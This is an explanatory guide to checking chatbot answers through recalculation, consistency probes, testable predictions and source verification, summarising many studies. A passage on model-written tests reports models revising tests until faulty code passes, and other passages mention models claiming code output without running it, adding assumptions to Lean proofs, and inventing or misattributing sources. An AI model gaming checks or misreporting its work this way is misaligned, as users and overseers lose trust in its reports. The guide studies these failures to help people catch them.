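Each row adds a month's interest and subtracts a payment. Copying the formula down to A361 gives the balance after 360 payments. The balance is 199,711.84 after the first payment and 0.41 after the last. The 0.41 remains because the payment is rounded to two decimal places.

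This test makes small errors easy to see. If the payment is 1 too low, about 694 is left unpaid at the end, because the missing amounts add up and gather interest. A payment of 944.83, which is 10 too low, would leave about 6,941. The borrower can see that the payment is wrong without knowing where the mistake is.

Small cases can test the formula itself. For a loan of P at a monthly rate i over n months, the usual formula is:

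payment = P·i / (1 − (1 + i)⁻ⁿ)

With n = 1, the borrower must repay the whole loan plus one month's interest, or 200,666.67, and the formula gives that figure. With a rate very close to zero, it should give almost exactly 555.56. Such cases can reveal a wrong formula, but they can't prove that a formula is always right. Padhi describes a pattern that held for five values in a row and failed at the sixth.

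The same habits work for other answers. A reader can check the solution to an equation by substituting it back in, and a budget by adding up the lines. If the chatbot converts a recipe or a fuel bill, the reader can write the units beside every number and check that they cancel. These checks don't show whether the chatbot had the right facts. The balance in the spreadsheet will reach zero even if the bank fixes the 4% rate for only five years, or charges a fee that the borrower forgot to mention.

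### Checking a long answer one fact at a time

A biography or a letter has no single number to put back into the problem. In *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023) had the model write a draft, list small questions that would test its facts, answer them and then revise the draft. In one example, a draft listed Hillary Clinton among politicians born in New York, but when asked "Where was Hillary Clinton born?", the model correctly answered Chicago.

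The researchers compared several versions using Llama 65B, an open model from 2023. In the joint version, the model wrote the questions and answers together, with the draft in its context. In the separated version, it answered each question in a new context without the draft. Another version added a step that compared each answer with the draft. An automatic checker then scored the facts in the resulting biographies.

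| Version | Facts judged correct | Facts per biography |
|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 55.9% | 16.6 |
| Joint | 60.8% | 12.8 |
| Separated | 63.7% | 11.7 |
| Separated, with explicit comparison | 71.4% | 12.3 |

The best version cut wrong facts from roughly seven per biography to between three and four, while losing less than one correct fact per biography. Separating the questions from the draft helped, but explicitly comparing the answers with the draft helped more.

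Asking separate checking questions works when a model can state a fact correctly if asked directly but gets it wrong in a longer answer. When asked for lists of people, the model got only about 17% of the names in its drafts right, but it answered about 70% of the checking questions correctly. Open questions worked better than yes-or-no questions, because the model tended to answer yes whether or not the stated fact was correct.

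Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026) later tried to build this habit into the model. In *Do I Really Know?*, they trained small models to answer a question, generate and answer a related one, answer the original again, and decline if the results conflicted. With one version of the training, the share of trivia questions that Gemma-2-9B answered wrongly fell from 22.0% to 9.7%, while the share it answered correctly fell only from 77.0% to 74.3%.

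Newer models don't necessarily gain much from the original method. Polat and colleagues tried it on four models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5. The error rate for chemical formulas fell only from 21.7% to 18.8%, and the rate for crystal structures rose from 5.8% to 6.0%. When software instead checked the formulas against a database and gave the model the correct entry, the formula error rate fell to 4%. Most of that improvement came from the two open models, since the other two already made few formula errors.

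For a long answer, a user can pick the few claims that would change what they do and ask about each as an open question in a new session. In a letter to a landlord, those might be the deadline and the amount owed. This takes less time than checking every sentence, and errors in the other sentences will probably matter less.

### Running code and checking proofs

Many chatbots can write and run a short program instead of doing arithmetic in text. Asking for a program is usually worthwhile when a calculation has more than a few steps. The user should check that the program ran, because a model can also write code and predict the output without running it.

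Software can also check a written calculation line by line. In *Catch It Where It Happens*, Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer (2026) connected three open models to a computer algebra system (software that works with mathematical expressions). Whenever a model wrote an equation, the system substituted numbers for the unknowns and compared the two sides. If they differed, it flagged the failed line to the model. Accuracy rose by 1.4 to 5.6 percentage points. A user can check a chatbot's claim that two expressions are always equal in the same way, by choosing a value for x and calculating both sides by hand.

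This catches faulty algebra but not a valid calculation that answers the wrong question. Running a whole program has the same limit. In the tax experiment, 66 of GPT-5's programs produced an answer, but 13 of those answers were wrong.

Proof checkers offer much stronger assurance for mathematics. Lean is a programming language in which people and AI models can write proofs precisely enough for a small, well-tested program to check every step. If a complete proof passes, the reader can rely on it without understanding it or trusting its author.

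Lean checks the proof of a formal statement, but that statement may not match what the user meant. A theorem about all numbers that meet certain conditions is true but useless if no number can meet them. Lean also has conventions that can surprise a newcomer. For whole numbers that can't be negative, it treats 3 − 5 as 0, and its standard mathematics library defines division by zero as zero. A statement written without accounting for these conventions can look like a familiar theorem but mean something else.

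A non-expert can look for such problems by giving a new session the formal statement without the original question, asking for a plain-English translation, and comparing it with what they wanted to prove. The translation may hide something odd in the statement, so it also helps to ask for a concrete example that meets all the conditions, and to try the statement on a case with a known answer. The proof should not contain "sorry", which Lean accepts, with a warning, in place of a missing step. The command "#print axioms" lists the assumptions a proof depends on, including any the model added to make the problem easier.

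## Asking related questions whose answers must fit together

A tenant asks a chatbot whether a dispute over a deposit is worth pursuing, and it puts the chance of winning at 60%. In a new chat, the tenant asks for the chance of not winning and gets 50%. The two figures should add up to 100%, so the tenant can tell that at least one is wrong without knowing any tenancy law.

A consistency probe requires only a rule that the true answers would have to obey, whereas a rederivation requires a second way to work out the answer. The probe therefore also works for forecasts that events won't settle for years.

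### How a probe works

Fluri and colleagues state the idea formally. Let f be the model and x₁, x₂ and so on the questions. P is a relation between the questions that a person can confirm, and Q is a relation that must then hold between the true answers. The model is consistent if, for every set of questions:

P(x₁, x₂, …) ⟹ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …)

For the tenant, P is "the second question asks about the opposite of the first" and Q is "the two chances add up to 100%". If even one set of answers violates Q, the model must have got something wrong, but its answers can satisfy Q every time and still be wrong.

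To run a probe:

1. Write down the rule before asking anything, because it is easy to explain away a mismatch afterward.
2. Ask each question in its own fresh context.
3. Compare the answers with the rule, allowing for rounding.

Fresh contexts matter because a model that can see both questions can make its answers match. Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to write out the opposite of each forecasting question and answer the two together. The two probabilities should add up to 100%, and the share of pairs that missed this total by more than 20 percentage points fell from 10.9% to 2.9%. But the model became no more consistent in other ways. The share of cases in which forecasts for reworded versions of the same question differed by more than 20 points rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

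### Chess, forecasts and bail decisions

The first experiments by Fluri and colleagues used Leela Chess Zero, an engine that plays far better than any human and rates positions from −1 for a guaranteed loss to 1 for a guaranteed win. Even a beginner knows that some changes can't affect the true rating. For example, it stays the same when a player makes their only legal move, or when the board is rotated in a position where there are no pawns and neither side can castle.

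Leela's ratings rarely broke these rules, but some of the violations were large. Its ratings differed by more than 0.25 in 0.05% of 400,000 positions with a forced move, and in 0.6% of 200,000 positions that the researchers rotated or reflected. In one position from a master-level game, it gave Black a 68% chance of winning, which fell to 0% after Black played the move Leela recommended. Letting the engine examine eight times as many positions in its search reduced the number of failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6.

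The language models in the forecasting experiment did much worse. The table shows how often they broke each rule by more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. The scale differs between rules, so the columns are easier to compare than the rows.

| Rule | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The chances of an event and its opposite add up to 1 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording the question leaves the forecast unchanged | 30.8% | 12.5% |
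| Records and running totals move in only one direction over time | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| The chance of A times the chance of B given A equals the chance of B times the chance of A given B | 68.6% | 58.8% |

Random variation explained less than a fifth of the large differences between rewordings, as the researchers found by asking an identical question four times.

In one legal experiment, GPT-3.5-turbo decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, then decided again after researchers made some of the criminal records better or worse. In 78 cases (5%), it refused bail to a suspect with the original record but granted it to the same suspect with a worse one. In another experiment, an older model judged whether cases before the European Court of Human Rights involved a violation. When researchers reworded the fact that most influenced the model, it reversed half of its "no violation" decisions.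 These models are long out of date, but the same tests still work on newer ones.

### Probes a non-expert can build

| Probe | One question | A related question | What must hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording | What is the daily limit of paracetamol for a healthy adult? | How much paracetamol can a healthy adult safely take in 24 hours? | Same amount |
| Reversal | Which is farther north, Rome or New York? | Which is farther south, New York or Rome? | Different cities |
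| Negation | How likely is this flight to land before noon? | How likely is this flight not to land before noon? | The chances add up to 100% |
| Reordering options | Is this rash more likely to be eczema, psoriasis or ringworm? | Is it more likely to be ringworm, eczema or psoriasis? | Same choice |
| Irrelevant detail | How much notice must my landlord give? | I have a red bicycle. How much notice must my landlord give? | Same period |
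| Relevant detail | What is the monthly payment on this loan over 30 years? | What is it over 15 years? | A higher payment |
| Parts and whole | How many people lived in Belgium in 2020? | How many lived in each of its three regions in 2020? | The regions add up to the total |

Rewording a question is the easiest test to build, and it produces many conflicting answers. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models factual and mathematical questions in several wordings. They switched off random sampling so that any change would come from the wording. In the worst case, a model gave a mix of right, wrong and declined answers on 47% of the questions. For GPT-4.1, the figure was 30% on short factual questions and 8% on difficult mathematics. Larger models and models that reasoned before answering were more consistent.

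Average accuracy usually changed by no more than five percentage points, because the rewordings corrected some answers and made others wrong. A user therefore has no reason to prefer the answer to the second wording. But rewording a question often produces only a few different answers. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), models answered four-option questions in six wordings and chose more than two different options on only about 2% to 6% of questions.

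Asking a question in reverse can expose muddled reasoning. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) describes models that, when asked how A relates to B, worked out how B relates to A instead. They then swapped the names in the final answer without reversing the relation, so "B is north of A" became "A is north of B".

Reordering the options in a multiple-choice question shows whether a model chooses an answer for its content or for its position. In Ding's shuffling test, the full-size GPT-4.1 was more consistent than the mini version, but its most common answer had the same content after the shuffle on only 56% of questions. Both models chose option D about 15% of the time, although D was correct for a quarter of the questions before the shuffle. They still avoided D when it held different content.

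Most of these probes test whether an answer stays the same when it should, and a chatbot that answered "two months" to every question about notice would pass them. Changing a relevant detail tests whether the model is using the facts at all, but the user has to know that the detail matters. A user can safely expect a higher payment on a shorter loan at the same interest rate, but can be less sure that a lodger's notice period will be different, because the rule might be the same in some places.

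### How a bettor could profit from two forecasts

Suppose the chatbot will buy or sell betting tickets at prices equal to its forecasts. A ticket that pays 1 if the tenant wins is priced at 0.60, and a ticket that pays 1 if the tenant doesn't win is priced at 0.50. A bettor sells the chatbot both tickets for 1.10. Exactly one ticket will pay out, so the bettor pays 1 and keeps 0.10 whatever happens. If the two forecasts added up to 0.90, the bettor would buy both tickets instead, for the same profit.

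A set of bets that guarantees a loss for one side is called a Dutch book. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that nobody can make one against a set of probabilities if, and only if, they obey the rules of probability. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes scoring a model by the largest profit per unit staked that a bettor could guarantee by betting against its probabilities. For the tenant's pair, the bettor stakes half a unit on each ticket and makes 0.05 units.

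Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, use a different betting rule, which penalises errors near 0 and 1 more heavily. A bettor who moves the price of an event from p to r gains log(r/p) if it happens and log((1 − r)/(1 − p)) if it doesn't. Negative amounts are losses. If the model gives p for an event and q for its opposite, the bettor moves the prices to r and 1 − r, which are consistent. The total profit is then:

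if the event happens: log(r/p) + log(r/(1 − q))

if it doesn't: log((1 − r)/(1 − p)) + log((1 − r)/q)

The bettor chooses r so that the two profits are equal, which makes the guaranteed profit as large as possible:

profit = −2 log(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

With p = 0.6 and q = 0.5, this is −2 log(0.5477 + 0.4472), or about 0.01, and r is 0.55. Paleka and colleagues count a set of forecasts as inconsistent if the profit is at least 0.01, so the tenant's pair just qualifies. The pair 0.89 and 0.01 also misses the correct total by 0.10, but the profit is more than five times as high, because changing a chance from 1% to 11% matters much more to a bettor than changing it from 50% to 60%.

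The researchers checked forecasts from eight models against ten rules, using more than one style of prompt for some models. Even o1-mini, an early reasoning model, broke the negation rule on more than half of the pairs.

They then compared each forecaster's consistency with its Brier score, the average squared gap between its forecasts and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not). In the table, a value of 1 would mean that inconsistency and inaccuracy rose together perfectly, and 0 would mean that they were unrelated.

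| Consistency check | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions based on news articles |
|---|---|---|
| All ten rules combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Conditional chances | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| An event and its opposite | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Rewording | 0.57 | 0.13 |

The best check is to ask for the chance of A, the chance of B if A happens, and the chance of both. The first two multiplied together should equal the third. If a chatbot gives a 50% chance of rain and a 40% chance that a match is cancelled if it rains, it should give a 20% chance that it rains and the match is cancelled. The simple negation check, which tests whether the chances of A and not A add up to 100%, was much less reliable. On the news questions, forecasters that did better on it tended to be less accurate.

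More capable models are both more accurate and more consistent, which explains part of the overall relationship. Their error rates on a standard knowledge test predicted forecasting accuracy nearly as well as the combined score did (0.55 and 0.38). The correlations also compare whole forecasters, so they can help a weak overseer choose between models, but they don't show that a particular inconsistent forecast is less accurate than a consistent one from the same model.

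Newer forecasters still have this problem, though the evidence is mixed. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that most models dealt reliably with events that exclude or include one another. But *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.1 with web search still broke logical rules about such events when it answered each question separately. One of the paper's examples is that a candidate can't be more likely to win by at least 5% of the vote than by at least 1%.

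Making the forecasts consistent did little for their accuracy. Moving them to the nearest consistent values improved the Brier score by 2.8%, while averaging ten forecasts for the same event improved it by 6.6%. When Yuan and colleagues had a language model with no special training reconcile the forecasts, the results were perfectly consistent but 4% less accurate than the originals. The best method used a model trained to compare the reasoning behind each forecast. It improved accuracy by 9.3%, but by only 2.7% without that reasoning. When two answers clash, comparing the reasons given for each is probably more useful than adjusting both answers until they fit.

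### How many errors altered questions catch

Software engineers have used the same idea since 1998, when T.Y. Chen, S.C. Cheung and S.M. Yiu proposed metamorphic testing. *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) explains it with a program that squares numbers. A tester may not know the right output for a particular number, but the number and its negative should give the same output.

*Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models with Metamorphic Relations* (Yang, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2025) uses related questions to look for false answers. Its method, MetaQA, has the model rewrite its answer as several statements with the same meaning and several with the opposite meaning, then judge each statement in a separate query. If the answer is right, the model should accept the restatements and reject the opposites. Including opposites helps reveal a tendency to answer yes, because a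 model with that tendency will also accept some of them.

With GPT-4o, MetaQA caught an average of 50% of wrong answers across three sets of questions, while SelfCheckGPT, which compares repeated answers to the same question, caught 31%. The published figures imply that MetaQA flagged roughly 4% to 7% of right answers, about as many as SelfCheckGPT. In one legal example, the model mostly repeated its false answer when the researchers asked again, but it accepted none of the altered statements as it should have. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the rates may differ for current models.

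More recent results on logic problems are less encouraging. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LGMT*, gave six models a set of premises and asked whether a conclusion was true, false or unknown. They then rewrote the problem without changing its logic. "All birds can fly", for example, became "Anything that cannot fly is not a bird". The check flags an answer if the model answers the rewritten problem differently. These rates follow from the study's results for 3,091 pairs of problems:

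| Model | First answers wrong | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Unflagged answers wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 27% | 38% | 22% | 22% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 26% | 31% | 17% | 23% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 28% | 50% | 22% | 20% |
| o4-mini | 31% | 29% | 19% | 28% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 30% | 35% | 20% | 26% |
| Llama 3.3 | 35% | 36% | 20% | 30% |

A pass from this check is therefore weak evidence that an answer is right. For GPT-5.2, it lowers the chance of error only from 27% to 22%. A flag doesn't prove an answer wrong either, since 62% of the GPT-5.2 answers it flagged were right. In those cases, the model's mistake was in its answer to the rewritten problem.

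Rewriting the conclusion produced a different answer in 34% of pairs, and replacing meaningful words with abstract symbols did so in 33%, but changing the structure of the premises did so in only 16%. Someone with time for only one follow-up question may therefore learn more by restating the claim they want to check than by rearranging the background facts.

### When answers clash and when they fit

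The user should reread the questions before blaming the model for a mismatch. Zhou and colleagues give an example in which "My car has four wheels" supports the conclusion "I own a car". If "car" becomes "vehicle" in the first sentence, the vehicle could be a quad bike. The conclusion no longer follows, so a model is right to change its answer.

Such shifts in meaning are common when software alters ordinary language. Terragni's group ran about 560,000 tests on three older models, which failed 18% of them. The group checked 937 of the failures by hand and found that only about 62% were real faults in the models. According to *LLMORPH* (2026), which describes the software behind these tests, the share of false reports ranged from 0% to 70% depending on the rule and the task. Zhou and colleagues avoided most false reports by altering the problems in formal logic before translating them into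 English. In their sample of 360 reported failures, only five came from a faulty translation or a misread reply.

A real conflict between two answers still doesn't show which one is wrong, and both may be. If the tenant's true chance of winning were 20%, then 60% and 50% would both be too high. Another related question can sometimes help locate the error. If the figures for Belgium's three regions don't add up to the national total, the user can ask for each region's figure again or look up one of the numbers.

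Answers that fit together can all be false. Andrews points out that a model can satisfy every rule of rational belief and still hold terrible beliefs. Paleka and colleagues note that a forecaster that gives every event a 50% chance passes the negation and rewording checks perfectly. A model that learned a false belief in training can also repeat it however the question is worded, a weakness that *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) identifies in this whole family of checks.

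A probe is more likely to catch such an error if it draws on different facts. Suppose a chatbot has learned the wrong birth year for a painter. "When was she born?" and "What is her year of birth?" will probably get the same wrong year. The user can instead ask, in separate chats, what year she died and how old she was when she died. Subtracting her age from the year of death should give her birth year, or the year after it if she died before her birthday.

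## Testing the answer against the world: predictions and sources

Checks against the outside world can catch errors that a model repeats in every session, as long as the user picks an observation or a source that would probably be different if the answer were wrong. A chatbot that has learned the wrong birth year for a painter may also give an age at death that fits it, so even a well-chosen related question can miss the error. A museum's page about her doesn't depend on what the model learned, and neither does a thermometer reading or a bank statement.

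### Turning an answer into a prediction

Suppose a laptop keeps losing its Wi-Fi connection. A chatbot says the laptop's wireless card is failing and suggests replacing it. The owner can't judge that directly, but can ask what follows from it:

> If this is right, what should I see, and by when? What would I see if it were wrong? What else could cause the same problem, and what would look different if that were the cause?

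A failing router could also explain the dropouts. In that case, a phone on the same Wi-Fi should lose its connection the next time the laptop does, whereas it should stay connected if the laptop's card is at fault. The owner switches off the phone's mobile data, which could hide a lost Wi-Fi connection, puts the phone beside the laptop and waits.

It helps to ask for rival explanations in a new chat, giving only the symptoms, because the original chat already contains a diagnosis. The model can also be wrong about what an explanation predicts, so the user should ask for the reasoning behind each prediction.

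### How much a result is worth

The strength of a test depends on how differently the two explanations predict its result. The likelihood ratio measures this:

likelihood ratio = chance of the result if the answer is right / chance of the result if the answer is wrong

A ratio well above 1 supports the answer, and a ratio well below 1 counts against it. To combine it with what the user already believed, multiply it by the odds:

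new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose the owner starts 60% sure the card is at fault and 40% sure it's the router, which gives odds of 60/40, or 1.5. The other figures in the table are also assumptions.

| Result | Chance if the card is failing | Chance if the router is failing | Likelihood ratio | Chance that it's the card, given the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The phone stays connected | 95% | 10% | 9.5 | 93% |
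| The phone drops out too | 5% | 90% | 0.06 | 8% |
| Restarting both devices restores the connection | 80% | 80% | 1 | 60% |

If the phone stays connected, the odds rise to 1.5 × 9.5 = 14.25, or 93%. The restart doesn't change the odds, because both explanations predicted that it would restore the connection. A chatbot may well suggest it anyway, and the restored connection can feel like confirmation. Recovery doesn't show that a cold remedy "works within ten days" either, since most colds clear up by then anyway.

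Dividing any other check's detection rate by its false-alarm rate also gives a likelihood ratio. If a check flags 60% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, a flag is six times as likely when the answer is wrong as when it is right.

The ratio compares only the explanations the user has thought of. The phone might stay connected because it uses a different radio band from the laptop, and something in the room is disturbing the laptop's band. In that case, the test makes a failing router unlikely but doesn't show that the card is broken. Before buying a new card, the user could try the laptop at a friend's house. A failing card should cause trouble there too, but interference at home should not.

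### Fixing the outcome in advance

As with a consistency probe, the user should write down what would count against the answer before running the test. A chatbot can make a bad result especially easy to explain away. If the phone drops out too, the chatbot's explanation may be that the faulty card is somehow disrupting the whole network. That could be true, but if the owner would have accepted either result as a sign of a bad card, the test could not have counted against the answer.

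Repeating a test until it gives the hoped-for result weakens it in a similar way. If the router is failing, the phone has a 10% chance of staying connected in any one dropout. If the owner watches up to five dropouts and counts a single success as a pass, the chance of passing rises to 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41% (treating the dropouts as independent). The likelihood ratio falls from 9.5 to about 2.4. The number of attempts therefore belongs in the written prediction, along with a deadline. For example, "you should wake less often within two weeks" can fail, unlike "your sleep should improve".

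Some predictions are too dangerous to test. Nobody should take two medicines together to find out whether they interact, or open a fuse box to check a diagnosis. Tests that can't be undone are also unsuitable, even when nobody could get hurt. A tenant who leaves after one month's notice could owe another month's rent if the landlord was entitled to two. Sometimes the user can test a prediction safely, for example by running a doubtful command for tidying up files on a copy of the folder. When no safe test is available, the user needs a source or a qualified person.

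Direct studies of ordinary users are lacking, so we don't know how often they choose a prediction that would distinguish between two explanations, or how many wrong chatbot answers they catch by testing a prediction. The closest measurements come from software, where models often write the tests themselves.

### When a model tests its own code

A software test is a prediction of what a program should return for a given input. Suppose a shop wants a program that takes 10% off an order, but the program adds 10% instead. A useful test checks that an order of 100 comes to 90, and the program fails it. But a model that works out the expected result by reading the faulty code may write a test that checks for 110. The program would pass that test, which makes the mistake look like the intended behaviour.

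In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) measured how often this happens. They took 145 past changes to three large open-source projects (SciPy, Qiskit and pandas) and planted small faults that the projects' own tests had missed. A model then wrote tests for the faulty code without seeing the correct version, and revised each test up to six times to make it pass.

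Between 8% and 17% of the tests locked the fault in, meaning that they passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct code. Only 2.4% to 4.8% revealed it. Most of the others passed on both versions or failed on both, so they gave no information about the fault. After several later changes to the projects, 83% to 91% of the tests that locked a fault in still did so. A developer who fixed the fault would see a test fail and might think the fix was wrong.

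This outcome was likely because the model, like several existing tools, treated a test as finished once it passed on the code it was given, so it tended to revise any test that exposed a fault until the test passed. The faults were artificial, and the researchers had already removed those that were easy to catch, so the rates may not apply to ordinary bugs, but the tendency to revise such tests probably does. Charoosaei and colleagues cite an earlier study in which tests written from faulty code caught about 14% of faults, down from 25%.

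Writing tests may not help a model much with its own repairs either. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, studied 5,000 attempts by six models to fix reported software problems. GPT-5.2 solved 71.8% of the problems and wrote new test files for 2.4%. Kimi K2 Thinking solved 63.4% and wrote new test files for 97.6%. Other differences between the models could explain that gap, so the researchers also told four models to write more or fewer tests than usual. The number of problems each solved, out of 500, changed by at most 13, which could be chance. A long list of passed tests is therefore weak evidence that a program works. *SWE Atlas* (2026) similarly found that better models wrote fewer but more precise tests.

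Writing a test's expected results from the request instead of the code seems to help. In *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions*, Ma (2026) gave five models plain-language requirements based on ten real bugs, but no code. The expected results the models wrote matched the requirements more closely than they matched the software. This was a small pilot, and Ma wrote the requirements after seeing how developers had fixed each bug. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) also found that tests based on a plain-language description caught more faults, but people still had to check that the expected results were right.

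A non-programmer can check the output of a program the model writes, because they know what the program is for. For example, before seeing any code, a shop owner can write down a few orders and work out the correct totals by hand, including an awkward case such as an order of zero. The program's totals have to match the owner's, even if the program passes the model's own tests.

### Does the source exist?

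Many answers make no predictions that a user could safely check. A tenant who asks how much notice a landlord must give, for example, can't test the answer by experiment and needs a source. Even if the answer includes a link, the tenant still has to check that the source exists, supports the claim, and is reliable.

Models can invent references, including court cases and web links. In 2023, a New York court penalised a lawyer in *Mata v. Avianca* for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tried to open every link that ten AI products had given in answer to research questions. If a link failed and the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, had no old copy, they counted the address as invented.

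Depending on the product, 5% to 18% of links did not open and 3% to 13% appeared to be invented. Some of the links that appeared to be invented may have been real pages that nobody archived. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate of apparently invented links, 13.3%, in "deep research" mode, which makes many searches and writes a long report. The rate for OpenAI's deep research product was only 3.5%, so long reports don't have to contain as many invented links as Gemini's did. These products date from 2025 or earlier.

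The failure rate also varied by subject. In a larger set of expert-written questions, 4.0% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's links on mathematics failed to open, compared with 17.4% on healthcare and medicine. Giving models a tool that checks links reduced the share of dead links to below 1% in all three models tested, though the tool could not classify another 10% to 20%.

The easiest check for a non-expert is whether a cited source exists. A reader can click the link and, if it fails, look the address up in the Wayback Machine. For a book, article or court case, they can search for the exact title in a library catalogue or an official database and compare the author and year. Asking the chatbot whether its source is real doesn't replace these checks, because the chatbot can make up the confirmation too.

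If a cited source doesn't exist, that is also a reason to doubt the claim. When a Canadian broadcaster asked whether Türkiye was in the EU, ChatGPT linked to a Wikipedia article about the "European Union Enlargement Goals for 2040". The *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), which collects such failures, reports that neither the article nor an official policy of that name exists.

### Does the source support the claim?

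A working link can still lead to a page that doesn't contain the claimed fact. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models research 130 questions and write reports with links. Software matched each sentence to its link and opened the page. A language model then judged whether the page was on topic and whether it supported the facts in the sentence. The table shows six of the models.

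| Model | Links that opened | Pages on topic | Claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

All of GPT-5.4's links worked and nearly all led to relevant pages, but the pages supported fewer than half of the claims. A quick look at where a link leads is therefore almost useless as a check. Newer versions weren't always better. GPT-5.4 did worse than GPT-5.2, and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse than Claude Opus 4.5.

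These figures may be too harsh. The software applied a link at the end of a passage to every earlier sentence that had no link, although the link may have been for only one of them. The judge also marked a claim as unsupported whenever it was unsure. An unsupported claim may still be true, but its link gives the reader no additional reason to believe it.

More searching made the problem worse. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4. The shares of links that worked and pages that were relevant stayed above 92%. The researchers suspect that models mix up facts when combining a lot of material. They tested only two models this way, but it may be safer to ask several narrow questions than to request one long report.

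To check whether a source supports a claim, a user can open the page, use the browser's search function to find the name or number in the claim, and read the sentences around it. If the page is long or technical, the user can paste it into a new chat with the claim and ask for the exact sentence that supports it. Searching the page for that sentence then shows whether the model made it up.

A small change in wording can change a source's meaning. The toolkit describes a Perplexity answer stating that Vladimir Putin had been president for 25 years. According to one of the answer's sources, he had *ruled* for 25 years, including four as prime minister. Sometimes a cited page contradicts the answer. In May 2025, ChatGPT named Francis as the current pope while citing a source that reported his death and his successor.

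### What journalists found in AI news answers

The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, had journalists check AI answers this way on a large scale for *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists then rated 2,709 answers in 14 languages for accuracy, sourcing, context, added opinion and the separation of opinion from fact.

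| | Share of answers with a significant problem |
|---|---|
| Any kind | 45% |
| Sourcing | 31% |
| Accuracy | 20% |
| Missing context | 14% |

The EBU's press release *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025) summed this up as assistants misrepresenting the news 45% of the time. The table doesn't justify a claim that strong, because an answer could count towards the 45% for giving no source even if all its facts were right. The better estimate of how often the facts or quotations were seriously wrong is 20%.

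Gemini also raised the average, with significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. Every question included an instruction to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, which may have made sourcing harder than in an ordinary chat. The journalists were also judging how the assistants treated work from the journalists' own employers.

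Assistants were improving at the time. In the BBC's own tests, the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% in an earlier round to 37%. They did best on simple, stable facts. Excluding sourcing problems, 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup had a significant problem, compared with 47% of answers about the death toll of an earthquake in Myanmar. A user with limited time should check most carefully the figures that are still changing.

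### Is the source reliable?

A source can exist and support the claim but still be a bad one. When asked whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Gemini quoted a comedy segment on French radio as if it were news. Copilot answered that NATO had 30 members and accurately cited a 2023 article, but by 2025 it had 32.

To judge an unfamiliar site, professional fact-checkers open new tabs and look for what others have written about the organisation behind it, a habit known as lateral reading. The page is a poor guide because its owners control the logo, the design and the "About us" text. A simple version, which Mike Caulfield recommends in *SIFT for AI*, is to search for the site's name together with the word "Wikipedia".

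Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew described the habit after watching 10 fact-checkers, 10 historians and 25 Stanford students evaluate websites. One task compared the American Academy of Pediatrics, the main professional body for children's doctors in the United States, with the American College of Pediatricians, a small group that broke away from it. All the fact-checkers recognised the Academy as the more reliable source. Most of the students preferred the College, whose website looked just as professional. The fact-checkers were also faster.

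To find out whether other people can learn what those experts do, Wineburg and other colleagues later tested six 50-minute lessons in a study of 499 high-school students. Students who took the lessons became better at judging online sources than those who had their usual classes.

Searching online to evaluate a false news story can also make people more likely to believe it, as Kevin Aslett and colleagues found in experiments published in *Nature*. In one experiment, the increase was about 19%. The effect was concentrated among people whose searches returned low-quality sites. Searching for a story's own phrases can bring up other sites that repeat it, so it's safer to search for the organisation or the general subject. All of this research concerned ordinary web pages, so it doesn't show how well lateral reading works on sources a chatbot has selected.

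The AI summaries that now appear above search results also complicate checking. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports on a test by the broadcaster NPR and the ratings company NewsGuard, based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than search engines, but the AI summaries did worse. Someone reading laterally should scroll past the summary to the pages themselves.

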